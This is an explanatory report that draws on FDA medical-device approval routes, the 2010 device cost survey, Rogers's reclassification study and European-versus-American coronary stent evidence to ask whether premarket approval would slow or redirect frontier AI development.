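# Would premarket approval modelled on medical devices slow or redirect frontier AI?

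## How medical devices are approved, and how software research differs

Premarket approval keeps a product off the market until a regulator has judged the evidence for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for new drugs and the riskiest medical devices, such as silicone breast implants. Most software reaches its users without anyone's permission. In most countries, the same is true of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. At a 2023 congressional hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI, and several later proposals called for licences (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*).

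The question became practical in 2026, when the United States government set up its own prerelease review of frontier models. Officials now have to decide how long a review may last and what it may block, two decisions that device regulators have been making for fifty years.

### The 1976 law and its three classes

Congress has required FDA approval of new drugs for both safety and effectiveness since 1962, but devices took longer. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026) recounts that President Nixon asked Congress for minimum device standards in 1969, and that the health department then convened a study committee. Ted Cooper, who ran the national heart and lung institute, chaired it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), the committee proposed sorting devices into three classes by how much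 regulation each needed. Reports of harm from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, increased political support for the idea, and the Medical Device Amendments became law in 1976. The law requires a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is a much lower standard than proof that nothing will go wrong.

Whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. According to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), the statute requires that the maker intend the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and that the product not work mainly through chemical action in the body, since that would make it a drug.

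Class I covers low-risk devices such as elastic bandages. They face only "general controls", which include registering the factory, labelling the product properly and following good manufacturing practice. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as stethoscopes, for which the FDA can add "special controls" such as particular labels or studies after sale. Class III covers devices that sustain life, are implanted or could otherwise do serious harm. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports that about 41% of the FDA's product codes are in Class I, 56% in Class II and only 2% in Class III, though that 2% accounts for a disproportionate share of spending. About nine in ten Class I codes need no premarket submission beyond registration. Full premarket approval is therefore the exception among devices, and "regulate AI like medical devices" could mean requiring anything from registration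 to a clinical trial.

### What a firm has to show

Class III devices generally go through premarket approval (PMA). The firm must supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, that its device is safe and effective for the intended use. The main difference from the lighter route, 510(k) clearance, is that a PMA applicant must show this without relying on a comparison to another device. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the 510(k) route as comparative. The applicant picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended use, technology and, where necessary, performance. Most 510(k) applicants do not need clinical data, but the average submission still runs to over 1,000 pages.

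Under the 1976 law, a device introduced since then automatically falls into Class III, however harmless, unless it has a predicate, meaning an existing Class I or II device to which it is substantially equivalent. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo request, which lets a firm seek a lower class by arguing that general and special controls are enough to make its novel device reasonably safe and effective. At first a firm had to file a 510(k) and fail before it could make this request, but since 2012 it has been able to do so directly. A successful request creates a new device type, and later firms can use the device as a predicate, which gives them an easier route than the first firm had.

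The table gives current counts, times and fees for each route. The counts and times come from the FDA's performance report for fiscal year 2025, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments*, and the fees come from its fee schedule for fiscal year 2027, *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| Route | What the firm must show | Applications received, 2025 | Time to a decision | Standard fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
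| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | 4,151 | 139 days on average | $28,653 |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, and controls short of PMA are enough | 69 | Goal of 150 FDA days | $191,020 |
| PMA | Safety and effectiveness, on the device's own evidence | 90 | 302 days on average | $636,732 |

The averages cover 510(k) applications that firms filed in fiscal 2024 and PMA applications that they filed in fiscal 2023, the latest years with nearly all decisions made. The PMA row includes major supplements to earlier approvals. "FDA days" exclude time when the file is back with the firm.

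### The 2010 cost survey

Neither the fee nor the review time accounts for most of the cost of approval. The usually cited estimates of that cost are $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for a PMA. Both come from a single survey, *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010).

Firms reported in the survey how many months each stage of development took and what they spent per month. Multiplying the two gave an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) product from concept to clearance, $24 million of it in stages linked to the FDA. For a PMA product the total was $94 million, with $75 million in those stages. The FDA-linked stages include getting permission for a trial, running the feasibility study and the main ("pivotal") trial, and then submitting the application. So most of the $75 million pays for finding out whether the device works in people.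 Firms would spend some of that anyway, since surgeons and insurers also want evidence, and the survey data can't show how much of it regulation adds.

PMA firms reported an average of 54 months from their first contact with the FDA to approval (or to the date of the survey, for those still waiting). The agency's own figure at the time was about nine months, counted from filing. Respondents needed an average of nearly 14 months to get permission for a clinical study and another 21 months to run the pivotal trial, which would account for most of the difference. The gap was smaller for 510(k) products, for which firms reported ten months from first filing and the agency reported three. Makower and colleagues attribute part of this gap to applications that firms withdrew and filed again, which restarted the agency's count.

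The survey behind these numbers covered 204 firms, about a fifth of those it was meant to represent. Most were small and early-stage, and the median firm had 33 employees. Industry associations supported the work and recruited the respondents, and the accountants who verified the results checked the arithmetic but not the method. An FDA spokesman said in FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010) that the low response rate might have biased the results. Makower and colleagues thought their respondents were probably the firms with novel products that needed clinical data, which most 510(k) products do not need. The $24 million figure is therefore likely to be far too high for a routine 510(k). The $75 million figure, in 2010 dollars, is more believable as a rough cost for a start-up with a new high-risk device.

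Each extra month in the PMA process cost respondents more than $740,000, which is more than today's entire application fee.

### What makes a rule "approval regulation"

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take some next step. PMA is the clearest case among devices. A 510(k) also qualifies because the FDA can refuse clearance, but it is a weaker form because the agency often accepts a comparison and some bench tests.

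Other rules that people sometimes call approval lack one of its two parts. Through registration, the regulator learns that a firm and its products exist. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* warns that registering a factory or listing a device does not "in any way denote clearance or approval". Disclosure rules require a firm to hand over information. For example, a 2023 US executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report test results, but they did not need an official's permission to release the models. Standards describe good practice, and a law can make them compulsory without giving anyone a case-by-case veto. Under liability rules, firms choose their own precautions, and courts act only after harm has occurred.

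These tools often operate together and can interfere with one another. Rogers notes that the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, so patients injured by an approved Class III device have less scope to sue. Anyone designing a licence for AI models would have to decide whether it should protect developers from similar claims.

The main reason to combine testing with a veto is that the veto gives the regulator a say in how the tests are done. A firm that needs the regulator's agreement has reason to test more than it otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods. It also has reason to behave well now because it will need approval for its next product. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main cost of this kind of gatekeeping is the experiments that come before the decision, and the 2010 survey, though flawed, suggests the same.

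### Permission to learn

A firm with a new implant can test it on the bench and in animals, but before putting it into a person the firm needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people. For a high-risk implant, it will normally also need an investigational device exemption (IDE), the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a clinical study. The firm then runs a feasibility study and a pivotal trial, and learns only at this stage whether the implant works in people. It next applies for premarket approval (PMA). If it later wants to change the design or the software significantly, it files a supplement and waits for another decision.

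A company developing a new language model trains it, tests it in-house, tries it on some users, releases it to the rest, monitors how they use it and revises it, sometimes within weeks. In most countries, none of this requires approval from a regulator or ethics committee. China, which registers AI services before release, is the main exception. Privacy and consumer law still apply. A university team would usually need its ethics board's approval to experiment on the same users, but the company usually would not. The FDA has no general power to intervene either. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's authority covers only software that meets the legal definition of a device. Even for that software, device review is an awkward fit, because it assesses a product at one moment and assumes that the product will stay largely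 the same.

An implant maker needs permission before it can begin the human research that produces the most important knowledge about its device. A language model developer gains much of that knowledge before public release, so a rule that covered only release would not stop its research. The developer could go on training, testing and using the model in its own research while the application was pending, though it would lose revenue and the discoveries that come from millions of people using a model in ways its makers did not think of. To halt research until permission is granted, as the device rules do, a regulator would have to require permission before training or before internal use. The licensing proposals differ on when permission should be required.

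Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make approval workable in medicine. The regulated product is identifiable, whether it is a molecule or a Class III device. Specialists know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage from a drug, and how to measure it. Hospitals, funders and insurers make it difficult to run trials or sell products in secret. They find that frontier models meet these conditions less well, partly because it is hard to say what the regulated product is and partly because nobody can yet put sensible probabilities on many of the harms.

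### Four effects to keep apart

People often mean different things when they argue about whether regulation "slows" a technology. The simplest meaning is a later release date. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 12 months and each review takes ten months, roughly the current PMA average. If the developer works on the next model during the review, every model comes out ten months late, but a new one still appears every 12 months.

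A slower rate of progress is a different and larger effect. Suppose the same developer cannot start the next model until the current one is approved, perhaps because it needs the revenue or the user data. Each cycle then takes 22 months, so the fifth model comes out 50 months late instead of ten, and the delay keeps growing. The review takes equally long in both cases, so review time alone is not enough to tell whether progress has slowed.

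Redirection means that effort moves to other products, places, firms or uses because one path is more heavily regulated. A device maker might stay close to an existing product to have a predicate, or sell in Europe first, as some firms in the 2010 survey said they did. Research can change direction a lot even if the total amount hardly changes. AI work might move to another country, or to internal use that a release rule does not cover.

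The last effect is on safety, which review can improve or worsen. Review may catch a dangerous product, or lead the firm to fix it before applying. It may also keep a safer product from people who are still using the old one, or push work to places with less oversight. Injuries can fall just because a rule keeps products off the market and fewer people use them, so counting injuries is not enough to tell whether safety has improved.

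## Device types moved to lighter FDA review

The FDA has moved some established device types into a lower class with lighter review and left comparable types where they were. This is close to an ideal test of premarket review, in which some products would get strict review and similar ones light review, and their outcomes would be compared. Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, uses these moves to estimate how review affects innovation, competition, prices and safety. Some of the study's results have changed a good deal over several drafts since 2022, the latest from December 2025.

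### How the comparison works

Rogers compiled every reclassification from 1980 to 2015 and studied two kinds separately: moves from Class III to II, which replace premarket approval with the lighter 510(k) route, and moves from Class II to I, which remove premarket review almost entirely. Each observation is a device type in a given year, and the types are narrow. For example, the FDA regulates daily-wear soft contact lenses separately from extended-wear lenses.

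The main sample includes only 12 device types that moved from Class III to II, among them contact lenses, spinal fusion implants, digital mammography machines and lithotripters, which break up kidney stones with shock waves. Rogers left out another 17 types that the FDA moved after a company or trade body petitioned, since firms tend to petition where they already have new products in mind. Patent filings for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, and their long-run increase was more than twice as large as for the moves that the FDA began itself. The sample of moves from Class II to I is much bigger, at about 120 types, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing. The FDA moved them in two batches, in 1996 and 1998.

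The method is called difference-in-differences. If patent filings for a reclassified type rose from 8 a year to 20, while filings for comparable types rose from 8 to 10, the estimated effect would be the extra increase of 10 a year. Because the FDA moved different types in different years, Rogers builds a separate panel of data for each move, with its own controls, and stacks the panels in a single regression. This avoids a known bias that arises when a type that has already changed class is used as a control for one that changes later.

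The result depends heavily on which device types count as comparable, so Rogers uses three control groups. Rogers prefers the "matched" controls, which are the two never-reclassified types whose averages over the previous five years were closest to those of the type that moved. The "intuitive" controls treat similar conditions at similar risk; for example, extended-wear lenses are the control for daily-wear lenses. The "later-treated" controls are types that the FDA moved in the same way after the study period.

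These estimates assume that the two groups would have developed in parallel if the FDA had done nothing. Rogers finds no sign that they were diverging in the decade before a move, and the timing often had more to do with bureaucracy than with technology. For example, the FDA took about ten years to announce the change for contact lenses because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential approval files. But the agency chose device types that looked relatively safe for their class, so the estimates apply to the low-risk end of Class III and of Class II, as Rogers acknowledges.

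### More patents, more products and more firms

The table gives Rogers's estimates with the matched controls. A dagger marks those that miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Per device type per year | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35† |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | no data | no data |
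| Firms patenting for the first time | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Hospitalizations reported | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Life-threatening events reported | 0.07 | +0.67† | 0.07 | −0.65† |
| Deaths reported | 0.08 | +0.89† | 0.21 | −0.43† |

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and device submissions rose by 140% to 315% according to the paper's introduction, and by up to 337% according to its results section, which includes more of the control groups. The new patents also seem to have been better, since later patents cited them two to three times as often and stock market reactions implied they were worth about twice as much. One of the new patents, for a soft contact lens, was worth an estimated $930 million and led to a market-leading brand.

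The number of firms submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, but only from one every 14 years to one every two years for a typical device type. Established device makers moving in from other product types added another 1.4 firms a year, so most of the extra entrants had dealt with the FDA before.

Inexperienced firms still had the largest proportional gains. Rogers ranked firms by the total time they had previously spent waiting for FDA decisions. Those in the lowest quarter increased their submissions by roughly 850%, and those in the highest quarter by about 50%. Among listed companies, patenting also grew fastest at those with the fewest assets. Rogers attributes these patterns to firms getting through approval faster with practice and to small firms paying more to raise the money that a long review requires. The newcomers do not seem to have been subsidiaries of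 large firms, since only one of the 20 new spinal implant makers that Rogers checked was a subsidiary.

Premarket approval had apparently both delayed the release of finished devices and slowed new research. Device submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, which suggests that firms already had finished products that were either unreleased or on sale in Europe. Patents rose gradually over several years, which looks more like the result of new research.

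Some of the increase could come from inventors switching from other devices to those moved to lighter review. Rogers tested for this in closely related device types and found a statistically insignificant fall of 2.4 patents a year. Even if that fall were real, it would offset only about a fifth of the gain. But the test covers only closely related types, so it would miss any money companies moved from quite different work.

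The effects of moving from Class II to Class I were smaller and less certain. Patenting rose by 62% with the matched controls, but this estimate is too noisy to rule out no effect. With the other two control groups, patenting roughly tripled. When Rogers counted only patents in the official health category, excluding drugs, the effect almost vanished. The 72% rise in firms patenting for the first time is better supported.

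Moving devices to Class I also seems to have made care cheaper. Rogers reports a 32% fall in the price of outpatient procedures that use the deregulated devices, but the estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to about 27%. It uses only 15 device types that Rogers, with the help of a language model, could link to a procedure in insurance claims. Human coders linked 48 types, and the estimate based on their links is a fall of about 13%. Prices did not change measurably after devices moved from Class III to II, but only three of those 12 types had usable price data.

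### What happened to safety

Rogers measures safety mainly by counting the deaths, hospitalizations and life-threatening events in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems. For moves from Class III to II, the paper's estimates are less reassuring than its abstract's statement that severe adverse events "do not increase" after reclassification.

Reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of one every four years. The estimate is nearly the same with all three control groups but is statistically significant only with the matched controls, so Rogers describes the overall result as no consistent change. In the appendix, which repeats the analysis with an alternative estimator designed for staggered policy changes, the rise is significant with every control group. Rogers's cost-benefit table includes about one extra death a year per device type, with a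 margin of error from slightly fewer deaths to more than two extra.

Total harm probably rose, but it is unknown whether the risk per patient changed. Submissions quadrupled, so surgeons were probably implanting more spinal devices and hospitals running more mammography machines, which alone would raise the count. Rogers could not adjust for use because too few of these device types were linked to insurance claims.

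By contrast, Rogers estimates that after device types moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths perhaps 40% to 70% lower. Inventors also mentioned safety more often in their patents. These results are surprising for a policy that removed a safety check, and one estimate in the table is a reason for caution. It shows reported hospitalizations falling by 1.77 a year from a base of 0.14, but a count cannot drop below zero. The estimate is possible only because reports rose steeply for the control types and much less for the deregulated types.

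Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, pointed to a likely reason in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, his discussion of the 2023 draft. He noted that MAUDE began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first batch of device types moved to Class I. Before then, the database held so few events that two groups could look alike only because both had counts near zero. If the control types had more unreported problems all along, the wider coverage would have made them appear to get worse.

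The 2025 version partly addresses this. Rogers split the reports by who filed them, and serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell after deregulation. For the 15 types with claims data, the decline was slightly larger after adjusting for the number of procedures. Recalls, which do not depend on MAUDE, followed the same trend in both groups for about seven years and then fell by roughly half among the deregulated types. But hospitals and distributors had been in the database for only a few years before 1996, so there is still little data from before deregulation. Deregulation plausibly improved safety, though the size of the gain is doubtful.

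### Liability as a substitute for review

Rogers mainly attributes the gain to the threat of lawsuits. In the early 1990s, courts often held that 510(k) clearance protected a manufacturer from injury claims under state law. Class I devices have no such clearance, so on this account a manufacturer whose hospital beds moved to Class I no longer faced FDA review but lost that defence in court.

The paper sets this out in a formal model. A firm under review has to meet a required level of safety and gains nothing by exceeding it, because compliance shields it from damages. A firm facing lawsuits keeps spending on safety until another dollar no longer saves a dollar in expected damages. Removing review therefore makes a product safer if, at the level the regulator requires, *c* < *L* × *d*, where *c* is the cost of a little more safety effort, *d* is the damages it would avert each year, and *L*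 is the number of years the product will sell, with later years discounted. If $100,000 of extra testing would avert $30,000 in expected damages a year for five years, a firm exposed to lawsuits has reason to pay for it, while a firm with legal protection does not.

The threat of liability is weaker for a firm that cannot pay damages. A company with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, even if its product does $50 million of harm, because it can go bankrupt. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. If liability explains the safety gains, they should be largest among wealthy firms, and Rogers finds that they are. After deregulation, the largest listed companies became over 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety. Smaller companies responded less, and their serious events fell less. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an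 insurer with money at stake would check their precautions.

The FDA deregulated again in 2015, moving more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. By then the courts had narrowed the protection that came with 510(k) clearance, so most of these manufacturers could already be sued and the move changed little for them legally. Rogers finds no change in serious events after 2015, and none in recalls for up to eight years. The number of firms patenting for the first time nearly doubled within two years, a much faster response than in the 1990s.

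Rogers takes the absence of a safety gain in 2015 as evidence that liability caused the earlier gain. But if the earlier gain came largely from the change in MAUDE, there would also have been none in 2015, when the database had no similar change. The legal timing also fits the liability explanation poorly. The Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from liability in 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, so the types that moved in 1998 probably had less protection to lose.

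The 2015 result is useful under either reading. Removing 510(k) review from a large group of low-risk devices brought in more firms and did no measurable harm when injured patients could already sue.

### How old a device type should be

Rogers also asks when lighter review becomes safe for a technology. Early on, nobody knows all the ways a device can fail, so premarket tests reveal a lot, and a firm worried about lawsuits does not know what to guard against. Decades later, engineers have written technical standards that cover the common failures, and another trial reveals less.

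To test this, Rogers dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, whichever came earliest, and compared its age at reclassification with how safety changed afterwards. Rogers measured safety by the share of reported problems that were serious, which depends less on how many people use a device than a raw count does. Safety outcomes were better for types that were older when reclassified. The fitted line crosses from worse to better safety outcomes at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II and about 63 years for moves from Class II to I. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of Class II types are over 63, so Rogers sees many candidates for lighter review.

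The general pattern makes sense, but the two numbers are uncertain. The 30-year figure comes from a regression that covers 25 device types and adjusts for several other characteristics. Some of those types were included because industry petitioned to move them. The 63-year figure comes from 293 types, but its slope is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The lower-risk devices also appear to take twice as long to mature, which is odd. And the share of problems that are serious can fall simply because people report more minor ones.

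The same regressions suggest a trade-off between innovation and safety. Among device types moved from Class III to II, the youngest had the largest increase in patenting and were also the most likely to have a worsening safety record.

### How earlier drafts were used

Commentators drew strong conclusions from the study well before its results settled. The headline of Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) makes three general claims, but the post itself is more careful, saying that safety was either negligibly affected or, for products exposed to litigation, improved. The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that when the FDA reduces regulation on a category of products, "safety actually improves". That claim ignores the distinction between the two kinds of move, and it fails for the riskier devices. Rogers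 wrote in slides from 2023 that moving devices from Class III to II "may decrease" safety.

ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) concludes that the FDA is too cautious. It argues that the FDA could have gone further because, among the device types moved from Class II to Class I, safety improved most for those the agency had scored as more dangerous. Fiedler found the consistency across risk levels somewhat reassuring, apart from the problem with the database. That problem is serious for this argument because wider reporting would have had the largest effect on the types with the most injuries to report.

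Rogers's Cato Institute summary of the February 2023 draft went further than the current paper on several points. The next table compares the summary with the November 2023 draft and the current paper.

| Result | February 2023, in the Cato summary | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firms, Class III to II | tenfold increase | tenfold increase | up 600% |
| Procedure prices, Class III to II | down 40% | no measurable change | no measurable change |
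| Patent quality, Class II to I | tenfold increase | tenfold increase | citations up 87%, not significant |
| New firms, Class II to I | up 200% | up 200% | up 72% |
| Procedure prices, Class II to I | not given | down 25% | down 32% |
| Yearly gain from deregulating all of Class II | up to $55 billion | up to $132 billion | no estimate |

The estimated 40% fall in prices was based on claims from a single university hospital system, and it disappeared when Rogers switched to a national claims database. The change in the estimated increase in patent quality, from tenfold to 87%, has more to do with the choice of controls. With the intuitive or later-treated controls, the 2025 version still gives increases of more than tenfold. Because the patent estimates depend so much on the comparison group, they only weakly support a precise claim in either direction.

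The $132 billion would have equalled 77% of all yearly spending on medical devices. The latest version of the paper drops that figure and keeps only the estimate behind it, a benefit of about $53 million a year for each device type moved from Class II to Class I. More than 90% of that benefit is the value of additional patents. Rogers counts 20% of a patent's stock market value as a gain to society and treats the rest as business taken from competitors. In 2023, Fiedler asked whether 20% was the right share and how the estimate accounted for the cost of the research. Both questions remain open.

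Fiedler's doubt about applying the results more widely also remains. The device types that the FDA moved out of Class III were unlike most of those that stayed, and none of the reclassified types was life-sustaining. For Class II, Fiedler asked why the FDA had treated the deregulated types differently from their supposed matches, and the new version does not fully answer this. Fiedler did accept the main finding on innovation, that classification decisions can have large effects on patenting and market entry.

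### The wait for first-of-a-kind devices

Rogers's evidence concerns improvements to existing technologies. For new kinds of device, the best evidence on review times comes from Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern 2017) compares the first high-risk device of each kind with those that followed it. The first devices spent 34% longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months. The study covers 1977 to 2007, according to an earlier abstract. Stern estimates that the extra wait accounts for more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

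Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that early movers had a regulatory advantage. Stern's explanation is that drugs are similar enough for the FDA to have settled ways of testing them, whereas a pacemaker and a breast implant have little in common. The first firm with a new kind of device has to work out with the FDA what evidence would convince it, and later firms can then provide the same kind of evidence.

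The delay had little to do with how new the technology was. The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy* describes Stern's example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. The agency later reviewed some modified versions under new product codes. These waited about as long as entirely new devices, even though FDA staff had known the technology for years. That suggests the administrative category caused much of the delay.

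Published guidelines helped speed up approvals. Stern studied nine kinds of device for which the FDA issued formal guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, nearly as much as the extra time pioneers had waited. The guidance could take years to arrive. According to MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals*, the FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent in 2002 but did not publish its criteria until 2008, after five firms had applied and it had cleared four of the products. Reviewers had also gained experience by the time guidance came out, which may account for some of the faster approvals.

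Small firms seem to have avoided being first to market with a new kind of device. The share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. Stern calls this consistent with delay costing such firms more, though small firms may also have lacked the money to develop a new kind of device. This pattern and Rogers's finding that inexperienced firms responded most when review became lighter suggest that strict review changes which firms innovate as well as how much they innovate.

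### What this implies for frontier models

Rogers finds lighter review safe for device types that are decades older than frontier models, and Carpenter and Ezell describe "deep ambiguity" about the harms these models might do. Developers' legal liability is also unsettled, and a large enough disaster would leave even a rich company unable to pay the damages. The device evidence therefore gives little reason to rely on lawsuits in place of review. It does suggest that strict review would reduce new work, most of all among newcomers. The first developers to apply would probably wait longest, unless the regulator published its tests and pass marks before they applied.

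## The same devices under European and American rules

Rogers compares device types before and after the FDA relaxed its rules. Researchers can also study review by comparing how the same product fares under two authorities that regulate it differently at the same time. From the 1990s until recently, European regulators required much less evidence for high-risk devices than American regulators did, and many of the same devices were sold in both places.

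### Coronary stents from 2004 to 2013

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. Both Europe and the United States put stents in Class III. To sell a stent in the United States, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that it was safe and effective, which generally took a large randomised trial costing tens of millions of dollars. To sell it in Europe, the manufacturer needed a CE mark, which allows a firm to sell a product throughout the European Union. It could choose among more than 70 notified bodies, which are private organisations that certify devices. The notified body checked that the stent was safe and performed as the manufacturer described, and a smaller, cheaper trial was usually enough.

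Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the two systems using monthly prices and purchases at 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in five European countries. They argue that the rules differed because of political history, not because Europeans wanted different stents. Congress legislated after the Dalkon Shield injuries, while European governments were trying to harmonise their markets without building a new bureaucracy.

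In an average month, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. The lead was 17 months for drug-eluting stents, the more advanced type, which release a drug to limit scar tissue. Four in five European stents never reached the United States, though these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

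European doctors also knew less about the stents they were implanting. Grennan and Town found a published clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. By the time a stent entered the American market, its trials had typically enrolled 1,313 patients over 28 months, compared with 280 patients over 19 months for entry in Europe. Trials in both places usually followed each patient for a year, so the extra nine months were mostly spent recruiting more patients.

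### What European doctors learned from American trials

A longer trial is worth waiting for only if doctors learn something from it that they would not learn by using the stent. To test whether they do, Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents already on sale in Europe, those whose makers were running American trials at the time and those whose makers were not. European cardiologists could follow the results of the American trials at conferences and in journals.

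If the trials were informative, doctors should have moved from the worse stents to the better ones, and usage should then have stabilised. Average use should also have risen, because doctors prefer a stent whose performance they can predict. Both happened with stents in American trials. Over two years, a measure of how much their usage fluctuated fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and their average use rose about 2.7-fold. For the other stents, the measure started at a similar level, 0.99, but fell only to 0.84, and average use rose about 1.6-fold.

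Trial results could also ruin a product. Johnson & Johnson bought a promising new stent called CoStar before its main American trial. The full results showed that CoStar worked less well than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed. Apparently even a large manufacturer could not tell from small early studies how good its device was.

The two-year comparison is noisier than Grennan and Town's description suggests, since the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant on either measure. But they have other evidence. They found no sign of this learning with angioplasty balloons, which face similar rules in Europe and the United States. And when they fitted a full model of demand to the hospital data, they found clear learning from American trials and practically none from ordinary use. The lack of learning from ordinary use is less surprising given that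 nobody in Europe was systematically recording which stent each patient received and what happened to the patient afterwards.

### How long the trials should have been

In the model, each piece of evidence is a noisy measurement of a stent's true quality. Doctors' remaining uncertainty, σ, shrinks as the evidence builds up:

1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × *T*

The 10.4 represents what doctors know about a new stent before any testing, based only on how much stents vary. European testing adds 18.8, and each of *T* extra months in an American-style trial adds 1.6. European testing therefore gave doctors as much information as nearly 12 months of an American-style trial.

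With no extra trial, σ is 0.19. It falls to 0.14 after 12 months and 0.12 after 24. Grennan and Town convert this into money by valuing an average stent procedure at $5,000. Doctors tend to pick stents they overrate, so the chosen stent is on average worse than expected. The shortfall is $560 per stent with European testing alone, $348 after 12 more months of trials and $252 after 24. The first extra year therefore reduces the shortfall by $212 per stent, and the second by only $96.

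Each extra month of testing delays patients' access to new stents and costs the maker about $1.6 million, a figure that Grennan and Town take from Makower and colleagues' industry survey. Some makers would abandon stents that could not earn this money back. Losing those stents would matter because new stents in this period were no better on average than old ones, and patients gained mainly from having more variety. Niche products are the least likely to recoup the cost of a large trial.

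Total surplus, the combined gain to patients and firms after the cost of trials, peaked when trials ran 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. At that peak, it was about 4% to 6% higher than under the European rules. The actual American delay was close enough to this optimum that Grennan and Town could not statistically distinguish the two.

The optimum in the table varies widely with the assumptions. The low end of each range assumes that makers drop stents that would not repay the cost of a trial, while the high end assumes that every stent still reaches the market, but later.

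| Assumption | Best extra trial time, in months | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 | 3.9–6.3% |
| Europe also learns from American trials | 6–13 | 1.0–2.7% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 0–17 | 0.0–6.3% |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1% |
| New stents vary twice as much in quality | 18–19 | 10.2–13.1% |
| No older stents are on the market | 7–8 | 3.7–5.4% |
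| Trials yield information five times as fast | 9–11 | 12.6–14.5% |

More uncertainty about a product's quality favours longer trials, while a lack of good alternatives favours shorter ones because patients lose more by waiting. Both conditions usually apply to a brand-new technology, so its novelty alone does not determine how long to test it.

Europe's lighter rules also depended partly on America's stricter ones, because Europeans got the results of American trials without requiring those trials themselves. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europe's total surplus from stents would have fallen by 6.4%.

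Better postmarket surveillance, the collection of evidence on a product after it goes on sale, could have made much of the wait unnecessary. If ordinary use had been as informative as a trial, the best policy in the model would have required no trials beyond Europe's requirements, and total surplus would have been up to 18% higher. For the United States that would be worth about $576 million a year. This is an upper limit, since Grennan and Town assume that the extra data cost nothing. Hospitals also don't assign stents at random, so their records would make it harder to separate a stent's effect from the condition of the patients who received it. Device registries collect such records, but according to *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on European registries, clinical outcome data exist for only a small minority of devices, even among high-risk ones.

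Grennan and Town acknowledge that their study can't show what would happen without basic safety testing, because both regions required it. They also take the stents that firms invented as given, which leaves out any research that strict rules discouraged earlier. Rogers measured that effect, and including it would probably shorten the best trial length. The users were also specialists who followed the research closely, and the trials were unusually good by device standards. *From Registry to Reality* notes that the FDA requires randomised, blinded, controlled trials from only a minority of makers, even for premarket approval.

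### Safety alerts and recalls

Grennan and Town measured how well doctors could judge stents and saw no sign that makers had sold unsafe ones in Europe. Evidence on injuries and product failures has to come from other sources, which for years were mainly interested parties.

Grennan and Town report that Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls between Europe and the United States for devices marketed in both. That comparison leaves out devices that the FDA never allowed on the market. The FDA responded by listing 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's effectiveness standard. Neither side's evidence was neutral, because the FDA picked its own cases and the American trade body AdvaMed funded the recall comparison, according to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation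 Perform*.

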